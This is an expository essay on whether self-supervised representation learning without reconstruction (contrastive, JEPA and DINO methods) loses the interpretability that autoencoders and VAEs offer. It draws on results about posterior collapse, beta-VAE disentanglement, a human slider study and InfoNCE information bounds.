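# Do representation learning methods without reconstruction give up the transparency of autoencoders?

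## Encoders with and without a decoder, and three meanings of transparency

In representation learning, a neural network turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a shorter list of numbers for other programs to use. The network is a function with millions of adjustable weights, and training changes them step by step to lower an error score called the loss. Much of this training is now self-supervised, meaning that it needs no human labels because the tasks are made from the data, such as filling in a missing part of an image. Some self-supervised methods rebuild the image and compare the result with the original, which gives researchers a picture to look at. Others compare only lists of numbers and never produce an image, and the worry is that nobody can inspect what the resulting networks contain.

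### Encoder, code and decoder

A 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a dog on grass has three colour values per pixel, so as an input x it consists of 150,528 numbers. An encoder f is a network that maps this input to a code z = f(x), also called a representation or a latent. ResNet-50, a common image encoder, outputs a code of 2,048 numbers. Nobody can tell by reading these numbers that the photograph shows a dog. A decoder g is a network that maps a code back to the input space, so g(z) is again a picture with 150,528 values.

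An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that train together to reproduce the input. In the simplest version the loss for one photograph is the squared distance between the original and its reconstruction:

loss(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

If one pixel of the lawn has a green value of 0.6 and the decoder outputs 0.5, the squared difference adds 0.01 to the loss. Training lowers the average of this sum over all photographs. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) writes the same objective with a general distance d(g(f(x)), x), which can be the squared difference or another measure.

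The loss alone does not force the network to learn anything. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)* show that if the code is as long as the input, the encoder and decoder can get a perfect score by copying. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the input, which has room only for a compact description. With a linear encoder, a linear decoder and squared error, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Deep autoencoders generalise this to nonlinear functions.

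He, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed the autoencoder's task in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their masked autoencoder cuts the photograph into 196 square patches and hides three quarters of them at random, so the encoder receives only 49. A small decoder takes the codes of those 49 patches, together with placeholder vectors for the hidden ones, and predicts pixels. The loss counts squared errors on the hidden patches only. If the dog's ear is hidden, the decoder has to predict it from the visible parts of the head and lawn. After training, He and colleagues discard the decoder and apply the encoder alone to complete images. The masked autoencoder is still a reconstruction method, though, and users can keep the decoder if they want it.

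### Losses computed on codes alone

A reconstruction-free objective has no term that compares pixels. One common method makes two altered copies of the dog photograph, such as a crop around the head and a version with shifted colours. The encoder maps each copy to a code, and the loss falls as the two codes move closer together. With this loss alone, the encoder could match every pair perfectly by giving all photographs the same code, which would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ largely in how they prevent it. Contrastive learning adds a penalty when codes of unrelated images, such as the dog and a lorry, lie close together. InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, measures how well a code's true partner can be picked out from N candidates. Other methods penalise redundancy between the dimensions of the code.

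Like a masked autoencoder, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) makes predictions about hidden parts of an image, but it predicts their codes instead of their pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA. It typically picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the photograph, and removes them from a large context block that covers most of the rest. The encoder processes the context. A second network, the predictor, receives the context's codes and the position of a target block, and predicts the codes of the patches inside it. The correct codes come from another copy of the encoder, which processes the whole photograph and whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and correct codes. A masked autoencoder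 has to predict the pixels of a hidden ear, including those of each hair, whereas I-JEPA has to predict only a few vectors, which may leave the hairs out. I-JEPA was designed this way so that its targets could omit unnecessary pixel detail.

In many of these systems the encoder has two parts: a large network called the backbone, and a small network on top of it called the projector, whose output the loss is applied to. After training, researchers usually discard the projector because the backbone's code works better for later tasks. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, put the usual benefit at 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Each image therefore has two codes, and the loss acts directly only on the one researchers usually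 discard. Any claim about what a method "keeps" has to specify which code it means.

The most common test of a trained encoder is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute codes for a set of labelled photographs and train a linear classifier on them, which multiplies each number in the code by a weight and adds up the products. In *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) say this is the most popular protocol partly because such a weak classifier depends heavily on the quality of the code. When a probe separates dogs from cats on new photographs, the code represents the difference along a straight direction. When it fails, the code may still contain the difference in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can use, so comparing the two kinds of probe gives some idea of how orderly the code is.

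### The claim

A linear probe produces a percentage but no picture. Bordes and colleagues objected that research on self-supervised methods had relied almost entirely on such scores, and wrote that modern methods, unlike older ones, "do not provide any direct way of mapping back the representation in image space". Balestriero and colleagues likewise wrote that "most SSL methods aren't shipped with a decoder", where SSL stands for self-supervised learning, and named the masked autoencoder as an exception. The agreement is no surprise, since Florian Bordes and Randall Balestriero helped write both works. A more telling concession comes from Balestriero and LeCun, who argue that reconstruction teaches a network the wrong things for recognising objects, yet attribute its continued popularity to samples that are "human interpretable".

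Two later works make the complaint in other terms. In *Probing the Latent World*, a single-author company preprint, Liu (2026) examines V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA for video. Liu calls its opacity "a necessary consequence of the architecture" because the model has no built-in way to turn its codes into something a person can inspect. In *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) write that codes from InfoNCE training remain difficult to analyse, partly because networks tend to spread a single concept over many neurons.

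These complaints call for different remedies. Researchers can add a missing decoder later. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that holds that a good representation should decode back into the original data, describes how to train a new decoder for an existing encoder. Bordes and colleagues did much the same with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and, in their version, uses a code as a guide. A decoder added after the encoder is finished and frozen is called a post-hoc decoder. Such decoders weaken Liu's word "necessary", which holds for the training method but not for what a researcher may attach afterwards. Concepts spread across many neurons, however, stay spread out no matter how many decoders one adds. Liu also objects that nobody can tell how much of an attached decoder's output comes from the code.

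"Transparency" covers three separate questions: what information a code retains, whether a person can interpret its dimensions, and whether a given readout accurately reflects the code.

### What a code retains

Two photographs of the dog might be identical except that the lawn is green in one and brown in the other. If the encoder gives both the same code, no decoder or probe can recover the lawn's colour from it. If the codes differ at all, the colour is recoverable in principle, though perhaps only by a very elaborate readout. Mutual information quantifies this by measuring how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. When green and brown lawns are equally common, the code carries one bit about the lawn's colour if it always distinguishes them and none if it never does.

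Balestriero and colleagues illustrate the two ends of the scale with a thought experiment in which a generator draws several pictures from the code of one photograph. If the code held every pixel, every picture would match the photograph exactly. If the code held only the class "dog", each picture would show a dog, but the background and colours would vary.

### Whether its dimensions mean anything

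A code might consist of just two numbers, the share of the frame that the dog fills, 0.6, and the brownness of the lawn, 0.2. Anyone who knows what the two numbers stand for can read it. Replacing them with their sum and their difference gives the code (0.8, 0.4). This code keeps all the information, since half the sum of the new numbers returns 0.6 and half their difference returns 0.2. But it is much harder to read, because neither number now stands for anything a person would name. If the first rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second stays the same, the dog grows to 0.7 of the frame and the lawn browns to 0.3.

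A linear probe can work equally well on either version because its weights can undo the mixing, so a high probe score does not show whether single dimensions are readable. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) therefore treats interpretability as separate from performance on later tasks. It sorts codes into clusters and measures how well simple predictors can identify the cluster from human-labelled concepts, the reverse of an ordinary probe, which predicts concepts from codes.

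Training on codes alone does not favor the tidy version. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the argument for a JEPA with encoder f and predictor p. For any invertible matrix A, such as the one that forms sums and differences, we can replace f(x) by A f(x) and p(z) by A p(A⁻¹z). The new predictor undoes the mixing, makes the old prediction and mixes again, so a prediction error of zero stays zero and a small one stays nearly the same.

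A plain autoencoder has the same freedom, so the missing decoder is not the cause. If the code is mixed with A and the decoder first applies A⁻¹, the reconstruction of the dog stays exactly the same. According to the MIT notes, a compact code for handwritten digits might consist of the digit, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, but there is no guarantee that training will find that code. A decoder lets a researcher change one number in the code and see the effect, but that change may alter the dog and the lawn together.

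### Whether a readout is truthful

A readout is anything that turns a code into a form people can understand, such as a decoder, a probe or a program that writes captions. Suppose an encoder reduces a photograph of a dog on a lawn to two entries, "dog: yes" and "outdoors: yes". This code is easy to read, but it doesn't record the lawn. If a researcher trains a post-hoc decoder for it on photographs in which most outdoor dogs stand on grass, the decoder draws a lawn under the dog because lawns were common in its training photographs. The lawn is correct for this photograph, but a dog on a beach has the same code, so the decoder can draw a lawn there too. A readout can also fail to show information that the code holds. For example, a small, badly trained decoder may render grass as a grey smear even if the code holds its exact colour.

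A language model attached to a frozen encoder can write fluent and even accurate descriptions from its own knowledge of language, whatever the code contains. Liu calls this the attribution problem. To avoid it, Liu drops the language model and assigns each code to one of a small set of symbols, without labels or captions to guide the choice. This removes most of the outside knowledge, but the symbols are also learned in training, and Liu grants that the result depends on how many symbols there are and how they cluster.

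An autoencoder's own decoder also adds information learned from the training data, even though it was trained together with the encoder. When a masked autoencoder fills a hidden patch in a photograph of a dog with a plausible ear, the result depends partly on the visible half of the dog's head and partly on the ears in the training photographs. The finished picture does not show how much each contributed.

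## What an autoencoder's decoder shows, and what it does not

A researcher can use an autoencoder's decoder in three ways: to reconstruct an input and compare the result with the original, to decode points between the codes of two inputs, and to change one dimension of a code and see how the decoded image changes. The last two use codes that no input produced, so their results depend on how the decoder behaves away from the images it was trained on.

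### Reconstructing one input

A green lawn in the reconstructed dog photograph, matching the original, is weak evidence that the code records the lawn's color, because a decoder that makes every lawn green would produce the same picture. A second photograph with a brown lawn would test this. If that lawn comes out brown, the code must distinguish the two, since it is the decoder's only input.

Missing detail is harder to interpret. When several originals share a code, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average. If a pixel on the dog's collar is 0.2 in half of those originals and 0.6 in the other half, the best output is 0.4, which matches neither. Blur is therefore often a sign that the code lacks something, though a weak decoder also causes blur. A low error on new photographs is better evidence, because it means that the code retains most of what varies in the pixels.

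### Interpolating between two codes

To interpolate between two photographs, a researcher encodes them as a and b, then decodes the mixtures (1 − t)a + tb as t rises from 0 to 1. Ideally, a dog facing left gradually turns into a dog facing right. A plain autoencoder does not guarantee this, because its loss measures only how well the decoder reconstructs training images from their codes. If each code is a single number, training could put one dog at 0.1, a lorry at 0.2 and the other dog at 0.3. The decoder could then reconstruct all three images perfectly and still produce a lorry halfway between the two dogs.

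Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced an autoencoder that makes such gaps less likely. In their variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a spread σ. The code itself is a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The loss for an input x has two terms:

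loss(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error. It measures how improbable the original is according to the decoder, averaged over the random draws of z. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for this input, also called the posterior, and p(z) is the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first departs from the second. Here it is a sum over dimensions of

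½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, and if it has those values for every input, it carries no information about the input. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 transmits a fairly exact value and adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The average KL term is an upper limit on the information the code can carry about an image.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains why this term makes the space between codes usable. The term pulls the means towards zero and keeps the spreads from shrinking, so each image occupies a patch of the code space instead of a point, and the patches overlap. A code in an overlap could have come from either image, so the decoder will sometimes reconstruct the wrong one. This mistake adds much less reconstruction error when the images are two similar dogs than when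 they are a dog and a lorry. Training therefore tends to put similar images next to each other, and a path from one code to another passes mostly through regions the decoder was trained on.

A larger weight on the KL term strengthens this effect. Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiply it by an adjustable number β:

loss(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and users who want readable dimensions usually set β above 1. This makes the reconstruction worse, because less information gets through the code. The KL term depends only on the encoder's output, so Denoodt and colleagues could add it to InfoNCE training in Smooth InfoMax.

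### Changing one dimension at a time

A latent traversal starts from the code of one real image, such as a photograph of a dog. The researcher sets one dimension to a series of values, keeps the others fixed and decodes each version. The values typically run from −3 to 3, because about 99.7 per cent of draws from the prior fall in that range. If the dog grows from picture to picture and nothing else changes, the dimension controls the dog's size, at least for that photograph.

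At its normal weight, a VAE's KL term does not guarantee smooth changes and good images along every path through the latent space. Burgess and colleagues compared traversals on images of a blurred white spot at different places on a black canvas. Two numbers describe each image completely. The ordinary VAE spread them over four dimensions, whereas a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. In the β-VAE, small steps along either dimension moved the spot slightly. The ordinary VAE mostly behaved the same way, but at some points a tiny change made the spot jump, and near those points the output was often poor or contained two spots.

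Smoothness doesn't explain why a dimension should match something a person would name. A plain autoencoder can replace two readable numbers with their sum and difference and reconstruct the input equally well. Burgess and colleagues suggest why a β-VAE might avoid such mixtures. Some factors, such as position, improve the reconstruction more than others, so the model benefits from encoding them more precisely. The encoder adds independent noise to each dimension, so it can give two factors different precision only if it encodes them in different dimensions. This explanation is a hypothesis, and unsupervised training provably cannot guarantee readable dimensions without extra assumptions.

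The same team tested which factors a limited code would store first, using dSprites, a set of images of small white shapes on black that differ in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true factors and raised the amount of information it could transmit from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats it transmitted only position. Size began to appear at about 6 nats, the reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4, and rotation had appeared by 23.8. Position came first because placing a white shape a few pixels off badly hurts the pixel score, though a person describing the picture would probably begin with the shape.

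Raising β does not always help. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), a study of the β-VAE objective, attributes the effect of β mainly to how much the codes overlap, and a large β can cause too much overlap. To choose β, Higgins et al. propose a search with weakly labelled data or, where there are no labels, "heuristic visual inspection". With visual inspection, a researcher keeps the setting whose pictures look best, so a tidy published traversal partly reflects human selection.

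### When the decoder makes no use of the code

VAE training can also end with an encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. The KL term is then zero and the code is pure noise. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the mutual information between data and code is about zero.

A collapsed model can still produce good pictures if its decoder is strong enough. An autoregressive decoder draws one pixel at a time, using the earlier pixels as context. Once it has drawn the upper half of a handwritten 3, it can finish the digit without any code.

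Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, showed why the VAE objective allows this. They call the average reconstruction error the distortion D and the average KL cost the rate R. The entropy H is the information needed to specify an image from the dataset, which no training can change. The mutual information I between image and code then lies between two limits:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

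The code cannot carry more information than the rate R, and the distortion D can fall below H only through information in the code. The loss of an ordinary VAE is D + R, the negative of the ELBO (evidence lower bound) in the title, and by the inequality it can never fall below H. Suppose H is 80 nats. A model with an empty code and a perfect autoregressive decoder has R = 0 and D = 80, while a model that stores every image completely has R = 80 and D = 0. Both reach the lowest possible loss. Each nat in the code lowers the distortion by at most one nat and raises the rate by at least one, so storing information does not reduce the loss once the decoder can model the images without it.

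Alemi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about a hidden yes-or-no variable. Their model was flexible enough to fit the data with or without a code. Trained on the ordinary objective, it reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly at a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the data equally well at a rate of 0.4999, and its codes formed two clusters, one for each hidden value. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results.

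They then trained twelve VAE designs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 209 runs. The best score, 80.2 nats, came from a run with a rate of zero. The table shows four runs that differ only in β, all using the same design with an autoregressive decoder.

| β | Rate R (nats) | Distortion D (nats) | R + D | What the decoder draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | good digits unrelated to the input; an 8 comes back as a 3 |
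| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the right digit and stroke width, with varying details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the right digit in the right style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly exact copies |

The first two runs differ by only 0.3 nats in total score, although one code is empty and the other holds the identity of the digit. Someone who looked only at the score, or only at how convincing the pictures were, would miss this difference. Comparing the pictures with the inputs immediately reveals the empty code. The second run is harder to interpret because it reconstructed one handwritten 2 as a similar 2 with a loop at the bottom that the original didn't have. Alemi and colleagues decoded each code several times to see which features stay the same and which the decoder fills in differently each time.

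*Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) disputes part of this account. It argues that β determines both rate and distortion, so they cannot take arbitrary values along the line D + R = H when β = 1. This objection to the theory does not undermine the results in the table, because those runs use different values of β. It still makes sense to report rate and distortion separately. But the rate measures only the number of nats, not what they describe. *Dueling Decoders* (2019) therefore checked whether a digit's label could be recovered from the code and whether the reconstruction kept that label. Its experiments suggest that the ELBO, the rate and the distortion may all be poor guides to this kind of meaningful content.

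Besides a strong decoder, a high decoder variance can cause collapse. This variance is the amount of pixel noise that the model assumes around its outputs. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that collapse occurs when it exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Above that threshold, the model treats even the largest differences between images as noise. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines a local form of collapse at individual data points, which an average rate over the whole dataset could hide.

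As a remedy, Alemi and colleagues recommend setting β below 1, whereas β-VAE users set it above 1 to get readable dimensions. Another remedy, called free bits, reserves a minimum KL budget for every dimension. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) defends free bits for ordinary VAEs by arguing that the output depends only on the code, so extra information in the code must help the reconstruction. It rejects free bits for its own JEPA, whose predictor also receives the code of the visible context and might get only noise from dimensions forced to carry information. The argument for free bits does not hold for VAEs with autoregressive decoders, because their output also depends on earlier pixels.

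### Can people use the dimensions?

A low reconstruction error shows that the information is in the code, but not that a person can find it there. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a target picture and a current picture, with a slider for each dimension of the current picture's code. As they moved a slider, the decoder redrew the current picture and a display showed how closely it agreed with the target. The task was to reach 90 per cent agreement, or 75 per cent on MNIST. Participants could skip to the next question after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 on MNIST. The target was itself an output of the same decoder, so a correct setting always existed. The test therefore measures how readable the dimensions are, not how much of the original images the code retains.

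Ross and colleagues used three datasets: dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines, a set of curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. For dSprites and Sinelines, each participant worked with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the real factors, such as the size of a shape or the slope of a line. MNIST has no known factors, so they compared the plain autoencoder and the VAE with three models designed for disentanglement, meaning one factor per dimension. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions. Its semi-supervised version also receives the digit's label during training and has a separate control for the digit. InfoGAN is an image generator that learns, without labels, to keep part of its input recoverable from the image it produces. Fifteen online workers did the slider task for each of the two artificial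 datasets. For MNIST, 105 workers did it, each with a single model.

| Dataset and code size | Model | Reconstruction error | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, 5 | plain autoencoder | 6.5 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | VAE | 8.1 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | ground truth | 8.9 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, 5 | plain autoencoder | 0.6 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 3.3 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | ground truth | 0.0 | 83% | 4.0 |
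| MNIST, 5 | plain autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| | VAE | 16.2 | 40% | 5.9 |
| | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | 62% | 5.0 |
| | semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 20.8 | 73% | 3.4 |
| MNIST, 10 | plain autoencoder | 7.2 | 35% | 5.3 |
| | semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 20.7 | 71% | 4.4 |

On every dataset, people solved the fewest questions with the plain autoencoder, although it reconstructed new inputs better than the VAEs did. Going from five dimensions to ten on MNIST cut its reconstruction error by more than half, but the median number of questions participants solved fell from three out of seven to one. Even that median is probably too high, because Ross and colleagues excluded MNIST participants who solved no questions. They kept only 42 per cent of the people who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88 per cent for the semi-supervised model of the same size.

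The pattern in response times is less clear. On dSprites, participants spent an average of 81 seconds per question with the plain autoencoder, 97 with the VAE and 49 with the ground-truth model. On Sinelines, they averaged 99 seconds with the autoencoder, 53 with the VAE and 70 with the ground-truth model.

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011. The difference in questions solved between the plain autoencoder and ground truth is significant at this threshold on dSprites (p = 0.0000006) and Sinelines (p = 0.00002). The differences between the autoencoder and the VAE are not (p = 0.0009 and 0.002), nor is any difference in response time. On MNIST, the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model do not differ significantly in questions solved (p = 0.0006), but they do differ in the error participants accumulated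 while they worked (p < 0.0001). The study therefore gives strong evidence of a difference between the best and worst models, but only suggestive evidence for the ranking of those in between.

Ross and colleagues grant that luck may play some part, since people who move sliders at random could do better with models that can draw fewer different pictures. But the semi-supervised model did better than the β-TCVAE even though it reconstructs a wider range of digits, and the Sinelines ground truth can draw every curve in the dataset. Think-aloud interviews with 13 students are also evidence against luck as the explanation. One student named the ground-truth sliders for dSprites during the first question: shape, size, rotation, and the two directions of movement. With plain autoencoders, students stopped trying to work out what the sliders meant, and nudged one after another while watching the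 agreement score. On MNIST, only about a fifth of them could give a label, such as "791", to any autoencoder dimension.

A row of latent traversal pictures in a paper is weak evidence that anyone can use the dimensions. In the study's second task, participants looked at static traversals, or at grouped example pictures, and judged whether a new picture's value on a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. Their scores didn't reliably distinguish the models. With example pictures on Sinelines, people scored 81 per cent with the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent with the ground truth. They were matching pictures without working out what the dimension did, and some real factors are hard to judge that way, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like one that has hardly turned.

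All the models in the slider test had a decoder, so having one cannot explain the differences between them. The models that did better were trained with the KL term, the penalty on dependence, the digit labels or the true factors. If "the transparency of autoencoders" means dimensions that a person can use, a plain autoencoder has little of it, so a method without reconstruction gives up little. But it does lose the means of checking whether its dimensions are usable. The slider test works only with a model that can turn codes into pictures, so a contrastive encoder would first need a post-hoc decoder.

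The codes in this study also had very few dimensions. Ross and colleagues doubt that people could understand a code with 100 dimensions unless only a few mattered at a time, and the ResNet-50 code has 2,048.

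## How contrastive and mutual-information objectives work, and what they let go

A loss computed on codes rewards an encoder only for keeping details of the input that help with a task about codes, such as recognising which two codes belong together. The details that the codes retain therefore depend on the task.

### Contrastive Predictive Coding

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss together with a method built on it, Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC). CPC suits data that come in an order, such as speech. An encoder turns each 10 milliseconds of sound into a code z. A second network reads the codes up to the present moment and summarises them in a context c of 256 numbers. The model then has to recognise the piece of sound that follows some steps later. It receives N candidates. One is the true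 continuation, and the other N − 1, called negatives, come from random places in the data. Each candidate x gets a score

f(x, c) = exp(zᵀWc)

where z is the candidate's code and W is a matrix that training adjusts, with a separate matrix for each distance into the future. The product Wc acts as a prediction of the future code, and the score is high when the candidate's code agrees with it. The InfoNCE loss is the negative logarithm of the true candidate's share of the total score, averaged over many examples:

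loss = −E[log( f(x_true, c) / Σ f(x_j, c) )]

If the true candidate scores 4 and three negatives score 2, 1 and 1, its share of the total is one half and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises its score to 12, its share becomes three quarters and the loss falls to 0.29.

For photographs, CPC cuts the image into a 7 by 7 grid of overlapping crops and predicts the codes of lower rows from those of upper rows. If the upper rows show a dog's head and back, the candidates for a lower crop might include its legs on the grass and a lorry's wheel. The model only has to score the code for the legs higher than the code for the wheel, without drawing the legs.

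van den Oord and colleagues had practical reasons for avoiding pixels. Simple losses such as squared error are of little use for predicting high-dimensional data, because many different futures are possible. A powerful generative model can handle this, but it needs a lot of computation, spends its capacity on relationships between pixels, and often ignores the context. VAEs with autoregressive decoders have the same problem. Most of that effort also goes into details that later tasks don't need: an image may contain thousands of bits, while the label for one of 1,024 categories takes only 10.

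### How much information the loss guarantees

A low InfoNCE loss proves that the context holds some information about the future piece x:

I(x; c) ≥ log N − loss

The best possible score is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), which measures how much more probable a candidate is after this context than in general. This ratio averages 1 over random candidates, so the ratios for the N − 1 negatives sum to about N − 1. If r is the ratio for the true candidate, the loss for one example is about log(1 + (N − 1)/r). When r is much smaller than N, this is close to log N − log r. The average of log r over true pairs is the mutual information, which gives the bound. Once r is much larger than N, the loss is already close to zero, and additional information can hardly lower it.

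With N = 256 candidates, the bound cannot exceed log 256 = 5.55 nats, or 8 bits. A loss of 1.0 gives a bound of 4.55 nats, enough to tell about 94 equally likely items apart, but far less than the thousands of bits in an image. The ceiling grows only with the logarithm of N, so a bound of 20 nats would require about 485 million candidates. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that the problem is more general, because any tight lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information.

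The bound is a minimum, so a code may contain much more information than the bound guarantees, including every hair on the dog's ear. But if the encoder can already pick out the right crop without the hairs, dropping them barely raises the contrastive loss. An autoencoder's loss gives a much stronger guarantee, since a low reconstruction error means the code holds most of the information in the pixels.

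The negatives determine which few bits the encoder needs. van den Oord and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech, in 41 classes. The probe got 57.3 per cent right when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6 per cent when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the voice alone rules out many candidates when the speakers vary, so the encoder has less need to record what the person is saying than when every candidate has the same voice.

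### Deep InfoMax

CPC matches a context with a later piece of the data. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) proposed Deep InfoMax, which matches a code with its own input. An extra network, the discriminator, receives the code of one photograph and a grid of patch features from either the same photograph or another one. It classifies the pair as matching or not, and the encoder trains with it to make the classification easier. *Establishing Deep InfoMax as an effective self-supervised learning methodology in materials informatics* (2024) applies the method to crystals, where it has the practical advantage that the network outputs a single score instead of a whole crystal.

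Success at this task raises a lower bound on the mutual information between code and input, but Deep InfoMax may still preserve less of the image than an autoencoder does. Hjelm and colleagues found that maximising information about the whole image, their "global" objective, often gave poor codes for classification. An encoder with limited room may fill its code with pixel noise, which also counts as information. Their "local" objective therefore maximises the average information that the code shares with each patch. Suppose the grid has 49 patches and the code has room for one more yes-or-no fact. A scratch on the dog's collar appears in one patch, so recording it adds at most 1/49 of a bit to the average, whereas recording bright sunlight, which affects every patch, can add up to a full bit.

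Hjelm and colleagues compared these objectives with a VAE on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on an intermediate layer and on the final code of 64 numbers. They also trained a post-hoc decoder and scored how similar its images were to the originals, with 1 for a perfect match. They used another network to estimate the mutual information between image and code.

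| Training | Accuracy, intermediate layer | Accuracy, final code | Similarity of decoded pictures | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 53.8% | 39.6% | 0.72 | 93 |
| Deep InfoMax, global | 46.8% | 29.1% | 0.49 | 50 |
| Deep InfoMax, local | 63.3% | 49.6% | 0.37 | 45 |
| Deep InfoMax, both | 57.6% | 18.6% | 0.53 | 102 |

The local version gave the best classification and the worst reconstructions. Its encoder discarded much of the pixel detail that the VAE kept, as its designers intended. The version with both objectives had the highest estimated information, yet its final code was the worst for a linear classifier. The information estimates are the least reliable numbers in the table, because a reliable lower bound of that size would need an impossibly large sample. They mostly agree with the decoded pictures, except that the version with both objectives had much worse reconstructions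 than the VAE despite its higher estimate.

### Training without negatives

Negatives prevent collapse. If all codes were identical, InfoNCE would assign every candidate the same probability, so the loss would be log N and the lower bound on mutual information would be zero. Methods without negatives need another way to prevent collapse.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The two networks receive differently altered copies of a photograph. Each outputs K scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, as if it were sorting photographs into K categories. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the teacher's probabilities as soft labels. No person supplies these labels, and the teacher's weights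 are a moving average of the student's.

DINO can collapse in two ways: the networks can give one category nearly all the probability for every photograph, or they can always give all K categories the same probability. To prevent the first, DINO uses centering, which subtracts a running average from each of the teacher's scores. If category 7 has a high score for every photograph, centering removes that constant advantage. But centering also pushes the teacher towards equal probabilities, so DINO counters it with sharpening. Both networks divide their scores by a number called the temperature before computing probabilities, and sharpening gives the teacher a lower temperature, which exaggerates the differences between its scores. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) gives the student's temperature as 0.1 and notes that the teacher's is lower. With two categories whose scores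 differ by 0.1, a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and a temperature of 0.04 gives 92 and 8.

In the DINO experiments, removing either centering or sharpening made the output constant. One category received all the probability without centering, and all categories received equal probability without sharpening. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) repeated the test without centering on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The average output vector grew rapidly, and the network got worse at classification as the vector grew.

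A JEPA relies on an asymmetry between its two encoders. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to lower the loss but treats the target codes as fixed, so it cannot lower the loss directly by making the targets easier to predict. The target encoder changes only slowly, as a moving average of the context encoder. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) gives this asymmetry a central role in preventing collapse, and the moving average proved essential in the I-JEPA experiments. But a collapsed JEPA would still have a loss of zero, so the asymmetry only makes training less likely to end there. A low InfoNCE loss guarantees that the code contains at least a few bits of information, but a low JEPA loss guarantees none, so researchers have to probe the code to find out how much it contains.

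### What altered copies teach an encoder to ignore

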